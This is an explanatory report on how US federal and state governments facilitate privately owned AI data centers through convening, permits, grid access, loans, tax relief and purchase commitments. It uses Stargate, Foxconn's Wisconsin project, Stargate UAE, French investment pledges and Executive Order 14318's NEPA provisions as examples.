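# Government facilitation of private AI data centers: announcements, permits, loans and purchase commitments

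## What government facilitation of AI data centers means

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Private companies build and own most of the large ones in the United States, but they depend on governments for permits, access to the power grid, and sometimes land or money. Government facilitation is public action that helps these companies build data centers without the state owning or running them. It differs from a state-run project, in which government funds, directs and controls the computing capacity.

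US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, a running collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

Computing capacity matters because developers have made much of AI's progress so far by using more of it, as Epoch AI argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computing used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year. That growth would soon stop without new data centers.

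### The parts and what they cost

Builders measure a data center's size by its power supply, usually in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, enough for around a million US homes. A quoted figure may refer to the whole facility, including cooling, or only to the computers (IT power). Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so comparing two announcements requires knowing which figure each company used.

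OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres, but land is plentiful and costs little compared with what is built on it. A site's value comes from its power supply: transmission lines, substations that step down the voltage, often gas turbines on the grounds, and diesel generators for outages. The buildings house electrical gear, cooling equipment and racks, which are steel cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pipes carry liquid coolant to metal plates on the chips.

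Chips and servers account for most of the cost of building an AI data center. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The total is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures as high as $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. These estimates probably differ partly because they use different measures of power and partly because they assume different chips.

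Epoch AI's cost model puts the annual cost of a site with 1 GW of IT power at about $8.5 billion, including running costs and the upfront outlays spread over the life of the equipment. Electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of that, or 7%, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its assumptions about how hard the machines work. The analyst Rasgon, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, gets $1.3 billion by using a price nearly twice as high and running the full gigawatt around the clock, but even that is a minor part of the cost. Overpaying for power therefore hurts an owner much less than waiting for it. At least three of the seven US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center venture, will burn gas on the premises to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes such choices as likely to save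 time and raise costs.

### Who builds, who rents and who lends

One of those Stargate sites, in Saline Township, Michigan, has a fairly typical set of participants. The developer, Related Digital, brought the site, arranged power with the local utility, DTE, and constructs the buildings. The tenant, Oracle, has signed a lease, will own the hardware inside, and will use it to serve OpenAI. Lenders provide most of the money for the buildings. Karen Fang, who runs infrastructure finance at Bank of America, described the deal to Gombar in *Bank of America's 'Robust' AI Data Center Deal Pipeline*. The $16 billion facility needed $14 billion of debt. Some banks worried about the size of the loan, so the parties turned to the bond investor Pimco and closed a 19-year financing about nine months after the deal began. The $16 billion evidently excludes the chips. Divided by the planned 1.4 GW of facility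 power, it comes to about $11 billion per gigawatt, which is close to what Epoch AI's figure for non-computing costs implies.

Lenders rely on the lease. Normally a company set up solely for the project borrows the money, owns the building and repays the debt from the rent. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the building. They mostly have to judge whether the tenant will still be paying in ten or fifteen years. A young AI company with fast-growing revenue but a short record leaves them unsure, so a richer firm backs the lease. At Lake Mariner, a site for the AI developer Anthropic, TeraWulf builds the data center, the cloud company Fluidstack rents it for an initial ten years, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack defaults. Google benefits commercially because Anthropic will use Google's AI chips.

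Chip suppliers sell or lease out the computers, and some also provide a loan guarantee, or backstop, which is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower defaults. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's Google chips, and Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the deployment, backs $30 billion of it. Epoch AI compared the interest rates, which are 5.75% on the largest portion with Broadcom's support and 8.5% on the portion without it. The supported lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise accounts for at most the 2.75-percentage-point difference. When a government guarantees a loan, taxpayers take on the risk that Broadcom takes on here.

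### One campus, from site search to first use

A hypothetical campus with 1 GW of facility power would cost about $30 billion, roughly $20 billion for computing hardware and $10 billion for everything else.

A developer starts by looking for sites that already have access to power. Google did this in Finland when it bought a disused paper mill at Hamina that had electricity, large pipes and a seawater tunnel, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. A government can speed up the search by offering its own land or by introducing the developer to a utility and a tenant. Governments can also block data centers. Lordstown, Ohio, home to a smaller Stargate site, has banned future ones, and New York State has announced a one-year moratorium on the largest.

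The next step is interconnection, the study and approval that a large power user needs to join the grid. Engineers work out whether existing lines and power plants can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would require. Regulators influence how long this takes. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six of the largest grid operators to speed up data center connections (PYMNTS, *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections*, 2026), though the order stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). One of the operators, PJM, has since proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). State officials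 can still delay a project after that. For example, a planned campus at Paducah, Kentucky, needs the state's Public Service Commission to approve its power contract.

If the wait for a grid connection looks too long, the developer may install gas turbines, which need an air permit. State and local offices handle much of the permitting on private land. Federal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies when a federal agency takes a major action of its own, such as leasing out the site. Each of these offices can handle its part quickly or slowly.

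Meanwhile, the developer signs a tenant and raises money. At this stage, government mostly affects cost. Suppose lenders supply $9 billion of the $10 billion for the site and buildings. A government guarantee that lowers the interest rate by one percentage point saves $90 million a year. Waiving a 6% state sales tax on the hardware saves the buyer a one-time $1.2 billion. Most states already exempt data center equipment, so Epoch AI's cost model sets sales tax at zero. A government commitment to buy some of the computing would make future income more certain, which also reassures lenders.

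Once construction starts, officials have fewer ways to influence the schedule. The frontier sites in Epoch AI's data take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, though the shortest time is a company's own projection. Epoch AI allows about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Labor and equipment shortages can lengthen these times. Federal loans can increase the supply of scarce parts, but slowly. In June 2026 the administration announced $17.5 billion to buy long-lead components for ten nuclear reactors, which would start running only in the mid-2030s, as McDermott and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*.

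A campus comes into use in stages, so any single opening date is a simplification. The Abilene campus was running at about 0.3 GW in April 2026, a quarter of its planned capacity, while crews finished the other buildings.

### The forms of support

| Form | What government does | Main effect for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Brings developers, tenants, utilities and investors together, or gives a private plan public backing | Partners may commit sooner |
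| Permits | Shortens, combines or waives reviews that it controls | Construction can start earlier |
| Land and grid access | Leases out public sites; changes the rules for joining the grid | Power may arrive earlier |
| Credit | Lends money or guarantees private loans | Cheaper debt, or debt that lenders would otherwise refuse |
| Tax relief | Exempts servers, buildings or purchases | Lower cost, usually with no direct effect on the date |
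| Purchase commitments | Signs a long-term contract for computing or power | Surer income, which makes borrowing easier |

An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a project's output, signed before the project is built. A government acts as an anchor customer when its early orders make a new plant or product worth building. President Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers everything in the table except convening. It also includes grants, which lower an owner's costs much as tax relief does.

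The forms of facilitation differ in how much the government risks. Convening and permitting rely on its authority and cost the treasury little. A guarantee costs nothing unless a borrower defaults, but then it may cost a great deal. Purchase commitments are the closest to a state-run project because the government pays for the output and gets to use it, but a private owner still decides what to build and keeps any unsold capacity. A project on public land can also be private. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the campus on a federal site at Paducah, NextEra Energy will own the dedicated power plants, and the project will use more than $100 billion of private money.

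Government ownership of leading AI supercomputers used to be more common. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) documents that companies' share of AI supercomputing performance grew rapidly while the share held by governments and universities fell. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% by the time of the study, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, which cites the study.

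### Additionality and the binding constraint

Additionality is the part of an investment that would not have happened, or not so soon, without public support. Suppose the imaginary campus would have opened in 2029 without help, but a faster grid study lets it open in 2028. The support has added one year of the campus's use. Going by Epoch AI's projections for Stargate sites due in 2028, a gigawatt of facility power would run chips with the computing capacity of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, so the gain is that capacity for one year. An official who credits the policy with the whole $30 billion campus greatly overstates its effect.

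Government help sometimes adds nothing. If the owner already planned to open the data center in 2028, a tax exemption only moves money from the treasury to the owner. If chips are scarce, filling the campus a year early may take chips that another company would have received, so the country gains less than the size of the site suggests.

How much a form of support can add therefore depends on the binding constraint, the scarcest input, which alone sets how fast capacity can grow. In an example from a Stanford course page, chip production grows 45% a year and energy capacity grows 15%, so usable computing grows 15%. A chip subsidy would then mainly add chips that sit unused in warehouses. The energy figure looks low, since BloombergNEF's count of the power drawn by computers in data centers worldwide implies growth of about 25% in 2025, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figure.

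People in the industry disagree about what most limits data center construction now. Fang, a banker who arranges these loans and so has reason to play down a shortage of capital, told Gombar that capital "is not the limiting factor" and named power infrastructure, skilled labor, equipment and supply chains instead. Epoch AI reached a similar view by looking at the loans: lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. But The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Both views could be right about different firms. A developer can borrow if a company like Oracle or Google is behind the lease, but may struggle otherwise. In that case, public credit would matter most to weaker borrowers, while faster access to power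 would help nearly everyone.

### Main US steps since January 2025

- January 14, 2025: President Biden signs an executive order on AI infrastructure, which President Trump revokes in July.
- January 2025: OpenAI launches Stargate with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX, as *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* recounts.
- July 23, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14318 on data center permits, land and financial support.
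- November 2025: The Department of Energy invites offers to build data centers at Paducah.
- June 2026: FERC orders six grid operators to speed up data center connections.
- June 23, 2026: The administration announces $17.5 billion in loans for reactor components.
- July 2026: The administration finalizes a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 Texas transmission projects, as Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*.
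- July 29, 2026: The Department of Energy announces the Paducah partnership, with completion due in 2031.
- November 2026: Grid operators file their proposed connection reforms with FERC.
- December 2026: The Army offers land at nine installations for private power plants and data centers, according to Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026).

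## Announcements and convening: the Stargate project

Stargate is the largest American example of convening. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the cloud and software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

### Promises made at the White House

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the money and OpenAI for operations. The US government was not among the funders, and Reuters' *Trump announces private-sector $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure* (2025) presented the plan as private investment. (OpenAI's request for federal credit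 came later.)

The government itself committed very little. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations" and to make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites, but his announcement included no public money, land or purchase contract.

The $500 billion figure looks more like a headline number that grew in negotiation than a construction budget. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, recalled at the event that he had promised $100 billion in December, Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and he had now come back with $500 billion. But a few minutes later Trump counted Stargate as an addition to Son's earlier pledge.

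The executives credited Trump. Son said they would not have decided to invest if Trump had lost the election, and Oracle's Larry Ellison called the project impossible without him. But Ellison also said the first data centers were already under construction in Texas.

### Building at Abilene and beyond

Land clearing at that Texas site, in Abilene, began around the end of May 2024, nearly eight months before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt (MW) gas plant there in August 2024 and received it six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the research firm Cleanview. Crusoe started putting up the first two buildings in September and ordered ten turbines in December. Trump's support cannot have caused any of these steps, since they all came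 before the announcement.

The joint venture did almost nothing for months. Ellison said in March 2025 that he had signed no contracts with it. Citing the Wall Street Journal, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that by the middle of the year the venture had still signed none and had cut its near-term plan to building one small data center by December. OpenAI and Oracle kept building at Abilene without SoftBank. In July they agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW more, in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years.

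In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites: two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and a Midwestern location later identified as Wisconsin. It put Stargate's total at nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion, and expected to secure the full "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" by the end of the year. The January announcement had included no gigawatt figure. In January Stargate was a new company, but by September OpenAI was using the name for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. Under this broader definition, OpenAI could meet its target partly with computing capacity it would have rented anyway.

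The list of Stargate sites has kept changing. Saline Township in Michigan became the seventh US site, and OpenAI has also leased a 10 GW campus in Ohio from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power and chose to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 0.9 GW site with Crusoe. The country probably lost little by the switch, since finding another tenant that quickly suggests that sites with power are scarcer than companies willing to rent them.

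### Capacity delivered so far

Epoch AI tracks the sites with satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show fairly reliably when a building is finished, but not whether its computers are running. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.6 GW of facility power in operation, because four of the eight buildings looked complete. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power, equal to about 0.3 GW for the whole facility, and halved its estimate on April 23.

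The latest figure for Abilene is 824 MW of IT power, the full planned size, with computing capacity equal to about 1 million H100 chips. Part of that figure is still inferred. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said on September 10, 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. For the last two, Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March about as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had then taken seven more months to open. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's opening from April to late May, so the same reasoning would now put the last building's opening at the end of November rather than the start. That makes 618 MW the safer figure.

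The table's Lordstown row comes from Epoch AI's April report. The other remaining rows come from Epoch AI's entries for *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*.

| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | In operation (MW) | Last observed state | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 estimated, 618 confirmed | All eight buildings roofed, July 2026 | November 2026 |
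| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 | 0 | First building partly roofed, April 2026 | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 | 0 | Structural work, June 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 | 0 | First building partly roofed, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 | 0 | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 | 0 | Groundwork, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
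| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 300 (facility power) | 0 | Some land cleared, February 2026 | Unknown |

Excluding Lordstown, the plans total 6.7 GW of IT power. About 12% of that is running by Epoch AI's estimate, and 9% by Oracle's count. The figures of zero running capacity are a few months old, and the first building in Milam County was due for handover in October 2026, so a little more may have opened since.

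Some of the dates have already slipped. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the two sites it was developing with SoftBank, Lordstown and Milam County, could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027. Epoch AI now expects Milam County to be complete at the end of 2028. The New Mexico campus, the largest in the table, has more serious problems. It is to run on gas-fed fuel cells, and in March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied them. The consultancy SemiAnalysis warned that gas problems could delay the campus by one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). In September Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a party's control, and asked to postpone lease and loan payments, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). Epoch AI estimated its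 completion date for New Mexico before Oracle gave that notice.

### How an announcement could speed building

An announcement that commits no money can still change what companies do. It may signal official favor, which leads regulators and utilities to prioritize a project. It may let suppliers, lenders and developers move at the same time instead of waiting for one another. It may also frighten rivals into building more.

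Economists have worked out the coordination effect most fully. The standard treatment is *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. In their model, one firm in each industry can replace craft production with a factory. The factory has a fixed cost F and then produces more cheaply, but it cannot charge more than the craft price. If customers spend y on the industry's goods and the factory keeps a fraction a of its sales as margin, then

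profit = a × y − F.

The factory is worth building only if y is greater than F/a. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny show that in their simple model, an economy cannot get stuck with every firm waiting for the others to create demand. A factory in that model raises other firms' sales only by earning a profit, which its owners spend. A factory that loses money lowers total income and makes the next one less attractive. An economy gets stuck only if an investment can help other firms even when it loses money itself. Higher factory wages can have this effect, as can a shared facility, such as a railroad, that pays for itself only if many industries use it.

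Data centers seem most like the railroad case. Suppose a turbine maker is considering a new plant that costs $3 billion, and four developers are each considering a campus. The plant would earn $1 billion, after running costs, from each campus's order. A developer gains $2 billion if its turbines arrive and loses $1 billion in land and design costs if they do not. If all four developers place orders, the plant makes $1 billion and every developer gains. If only one does, the plant would lose $2 billion, so it isn't built and that developer loses its $1 billion. It is therefore stable for all five companies to go ahead or for none to, because no company can do better by changing course alone. A president who convinces each company that the others will go ahead can move them from the bad outcome to the good one at no public expense.

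An announcement like this helps only under fairly narrow conditions. It adds nothing if the developers would have ordered anyway. If the turbine plant takes five years to build, agreeing today will not help a campus due in two years. The companies also have to believe what they are told, which is hard when there is no penalty for exaggerating.

### Evidence for each effect

Comparing permit and connection times at Stargate sites with those at similar sites that had no White House launch could show whether Stargate received official favor. No published study appears to have done this. OpenAI credits Trump's policies with moving the project along "more quickly than expected", but it gives no example, and it has an incentive to say so because it depends on the administration's goodwill.

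A rough comparison suggests that a large campus can be built quickly without a presidential launch. Amazon started building a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Crusoe started Abilene. New Carlisle relied on grid power and had no presidential launch. It passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much, according to Cleanview. Crusoe finished its first two buildings at Abilene within 12 months of starting construction, faster than any others Cleanview has measured, but the third and fourth, due in March 2026, were still offline in June. By late November, Epoch AI ranked Abilene third among the 99 AI data centers it covers, behind New Carlisle and Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Abilene accounted for about 5% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites.

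On-site power, the help that Trump emphasized, has also been expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants but not chips. Cleanview puts the typical cost of an empty building with a power supply at $9 to $11 billion. A comparison of two campuses proves little, since their designs and developers differ. Still, there is little sign that presidential backing put Stargate ahead at any point. In New Mexico, a state office blocked the gas pipeline despite that backing.

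Strong evidence that the announcement helped coordination would be suppliers expanding, or lenders committing money, because they expected the whole project to go ahead. The best sign of this is OpenAI's search for sites. Ten days after the launch, OpenAI requested proposals for land and power and received over 300 from more than 30 states. This quickly gave it a wide choice of locations, though a company as well known as OpenAI could probably have run such a search without a president's involvement. Competition among towns may also have increased the tax breaks on offer more than the number of data centers.

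Suppliers behaved less as the big push theory would predict. The three leading makers of large combined-cycle gas turbines had lost money when an earlier gas boom collapsed in the 2000s. According to Cleanview, they said they would not expand production much, and raised prices instead. Waits for these turbines reached seven years, and Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines. The chipmaker Nvidia did pledge up to $100 billion to OpenAI, but only eight months after the launch and in a letter of intent. The two private companies made this deal for their own commercial reasons. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the deal more significant than the new sites because it let OpenAI pay for chips as its revenue came in.

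The main evidence that the Stargate launch led rivals to spend more is the timing. Three days after the launch, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would spend $60 to $65 billion in 2025, well above what analysts had expected, and in July he promised hundreds of billions for giant data centers. But large budgets take longer than three days to prepare, Meta had announced its Louisiana campus in December 2024, and Microsoft had published an $80 billion spending plan in early January. The companies' internal plans from just before and just after January 21 would settle the question, but none are public. Without them, the simpler explanation is that all these companies were responding to the same demand for AI.

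### Foxconn in Wisconsin

Suppliers had good reason to be wary of White House announcements. In July 2017 Trump and Terry Gou, the founder of the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn, announced a $10 billion display factory in Wisconsin with up to 13,000 jobs. The project had far more government support than Stargate received in January 2025. The state offered about $3 billion in incentives, and local governments bought land and paid for roads and water lines.

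Foxconn soon shrank the planned factory and changed what it would make. In 2021 it signed a new contract with the state that cut the investment to $672 million, the jobs to 1,454 and the state tax credits to at most $80 million. Wisconsin avoided most of the cost because it had tied the credits to jobs and investment. The local governments had spent their money in advance and had no such protection.

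Foxconn lacked a good commercial reason to make displays in Wisconsin, and a presidential announcement could not supply one. Stargate started with a customer that wanted the product and a site already under construction, which probably explains more of Abilene's progress than the White House announcement does.

Microsoft has since bought much of the land and is building its Fairwater campus there. With 2,263 MW of IT power planned for 2028, Fairwater is the largest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The roads, water and power lines intended for Foxconn may well have helped attract Microsoft, but no one in 2017 had promised or planned a data center.

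### Abu Dhabi and France

The US government had much more leverage in the United Arab Emirates, because American rules required a licence to export advanced AI chips there. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank, the networking company Cisco and the Emirati AI company G42 announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. They planned 200 MW in 2026 and 1 GW later, on an Abu Dhabi campus meant to reach 5 GW. ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* quotes OpenAI's description of the project as "developed in close coordination with the U.S. government".

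Stargate UAE needed the government's consent because the campus could not operate without licensed chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reports that the export agreements allow 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. A building at Abilene holds about 50,000 chips and uses 103 MW of IT power. At that ratio, a year's allowance would fill roughly the first 200 MW, and filling a full gigawatt would take about five years. Newer chips each draw more power, which would shorten that time, but the licences could easily limit how fast the campus grows.

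Land clearing started in June 2025, within weeks of the announcement. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still listed no capacity in operation. It estimated that the first 200 MW would open around the start of December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the December date is a projection based on the construction progress at that time. The US government's contribution was to relax one of its own restrictions, and some of the chips might otherwise have gone to data centers elsewhere.

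In February 2025, three weeks after the Stargate announcement, President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of investment pledges at the Paris AI summit. The pledges came mostly from private and foreign investors, and Macron called them France's equivalent of Stargate. This is reasonable evidence that announcements draw rival announcements from other governments. Macron could also offer data center developers plentiful nuclear power and 35 sites that officials had already screened.

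The UAE promised €30 to €50 billion, centered on a 1 GW campus. This pledge led to the largest French project, at Fouju, southeast of Paris, where MGX, Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and the public investment bank Bpifrance plan a campus of up to 1.4 GW. The partners originally intended to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. The Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion, most of it through Data4, a data center operator it already owned. Data4 was already expanding in France, so much of Brookfield's money might have come without a summit.

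## Federal permits and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, six months after the Stargate launch, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on data center permits. The plan's recommendations have no legal force. The order binds federal agencies, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Both deal mainly with federal environmental rules, which have little effect on many data centers on private land.

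### The plan's infrastructure agenda

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three parts. The second, on infrastructure, has eight headings:

- Permits: exempt routine data center work from environmental review, put more projects into the FAST-41 permit program, consider a nationwide wetlands permit, loosen air, water and waste rules, open federal land, and keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the new infrastructure.
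- The power grid: keep existing plants open, get more out of existing lines, and connect reliable new sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants sooner.
- Chips: revive domestic manufacturing and drop unrelated conditions from its subsidies.
- Military and intelligence computing: build high-security data centers to new technical standards.
- Workforce: train electricians, cooling technicians and other trades.
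- Cybersecurity: set up a center where companies and agencies share information on AI-related threats.
- Secure design: make the AI systems that government uses harder to tamper with.
- Incident response: prepare federal agencies for AI failures.

The plan's measures on permits, power and labor are the ones that could help a private campus open sooner. The plan sought to end or greatly shorten environmental reviews of data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). It was weaker on power, since neither the plan nor the order gave express direction to FERC, the federal energy regulator, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* points out. FERC did not order faster grid connections until eleven months later.

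### The terms of Executive Order 14318

The Federal Register text defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. A project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 MW of load, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it. Any data center that meets the definition already qualifies by its load, so the other criteria matter mainly for supporting projects, such as chip factories, transmission lines and power plants. Eligible power plants run on gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal energy, or on another "dispatchable baseload" source, which excludes ordinary wind and solar farms.

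Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has found normally harmless to the environment and can approve without a full NEPA review. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, was to work with agencies on new exclusions.

Under the order, agencies also presume that federal loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives do not trigger NEPA if they cover less than half of a project's cost, on the reasoning that an agency paying a minority share does not control the project. But the order does not define "total project costs", and the definition could determine whether the presumption applies. For the hypothetical 1 GW campus described earlier, a $9 billion federal loan would cover 90% of the cost of the site and buildings, but only 30% of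 the cost with the computers included. A court would in any case apply the statute, under which the answer depends on how much control the agency has over the use of the money.

Most of the remaining permit provisions directed agencies to work on their own rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to revise regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws, and to help developers reuse polluted industrial sites. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and streams. Wildlife agencies were to do a single assessment of common construction activities for the next ten years instead of assessing each project separately. The order also offered public land and financial support.

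### How a NEPA review runs

NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it, but not to choose the least harmful option. The agency first determines whether the decision is a "major federal action". If it is and a categorical exclusion applies, staff check for unusual circumstances, such as a protected species on the site, and can often finish within weeks. Otherwise the agency usually writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study that ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a longer environmental impact statement.

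A project with significant environmental effects needs an environmental impact statement. The agency announces the study, asks the public what it should cover, publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version and issues its decision. In 2023 Congress set limits of one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement, though agencies can extend them. The Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. By 2024 the median had fallen to a little over two years. An exclusion could save a developer two years, or only a few months if the project would otherwise have needed just a short assessment.

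Opponents can normally sue for up to six years after the decision. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer to agencies on how much to study, and held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects that its approval might encourage. This ruling may well help developers more than the order's NEPA provisions, since it covers every federal review and a later president cannot revoke it.

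FAST-41 does not change these legal tests. Under it, staff coordinate the agencies involved in a large project, and those agencies must agree on a full permit timetable and post it on a public dashboard. Coverage also shortens the deadline for filing lawsuits to two years.

### When a private project needs a federal permit

A company that builds on private land with private money needs no NEPA review unless a federal agency has to approve some part of the project. Often that part involves filling a federally protected stream or wetland, which requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Mitchell Williams' *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act* (2026) explains that the Corps grants individual permits case by case, while a nationwide permit gives standing permission for every activity that fits its description. Each individual permit requires its own NEPA review, whereas the Corps has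 already done the review for a nationwide permit. A developer may also be able to avoid needing a permit by moving a building away from the stream or wetland.

State and local agencies issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and a 1974 law exempts actions under the act from NEPA. Gas turbines or a large bank of diesel generators can make a campus a "major source" of pollution, which needs a New Source Review permit before construction starts. A major source also needs an operating permit, though an owner can avoid this requirement by accepting enforceable limits that keep emissions below the threshold, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025). The wait for a permit can be short, as it was for Abilene's gas plant.

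Other federal triggers include an interstate gas pipeline, which needs FERC's approval, and a site on federal land. Heatmap, an energy news outlet that also sells data on local disputes, estimates that less than 1% of proposed data centers are on federal land. Conservation advocates found only 17 applications to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the most federal land, compared with more than 2,800 data centers in development nationwide.

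The order's NEPA provisions could save a year or more for a campus that has to fill a large wetland, but they save no time for one built on dry private land and powered by the grid.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Army Corps acted first. In January 2026 it published 57 nationwide permits, valid for five years from March 15, and explicitly made data centers eligible, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026). The only new permit is for fish passages. The Corps added data centers to an existing permit for commercial developments, which has long applied only to projects that fill at most half an acre of water or wetland. The Action Plan had suggested a much broader permit that fits the size of a modern AI data center and lets builders start without notifying the Corps.

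NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* objects to "a new shortcut for data centers". The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) calls the changes modest overall. That seems more accurate for data centers, since many could probably have used the commercial permit already.

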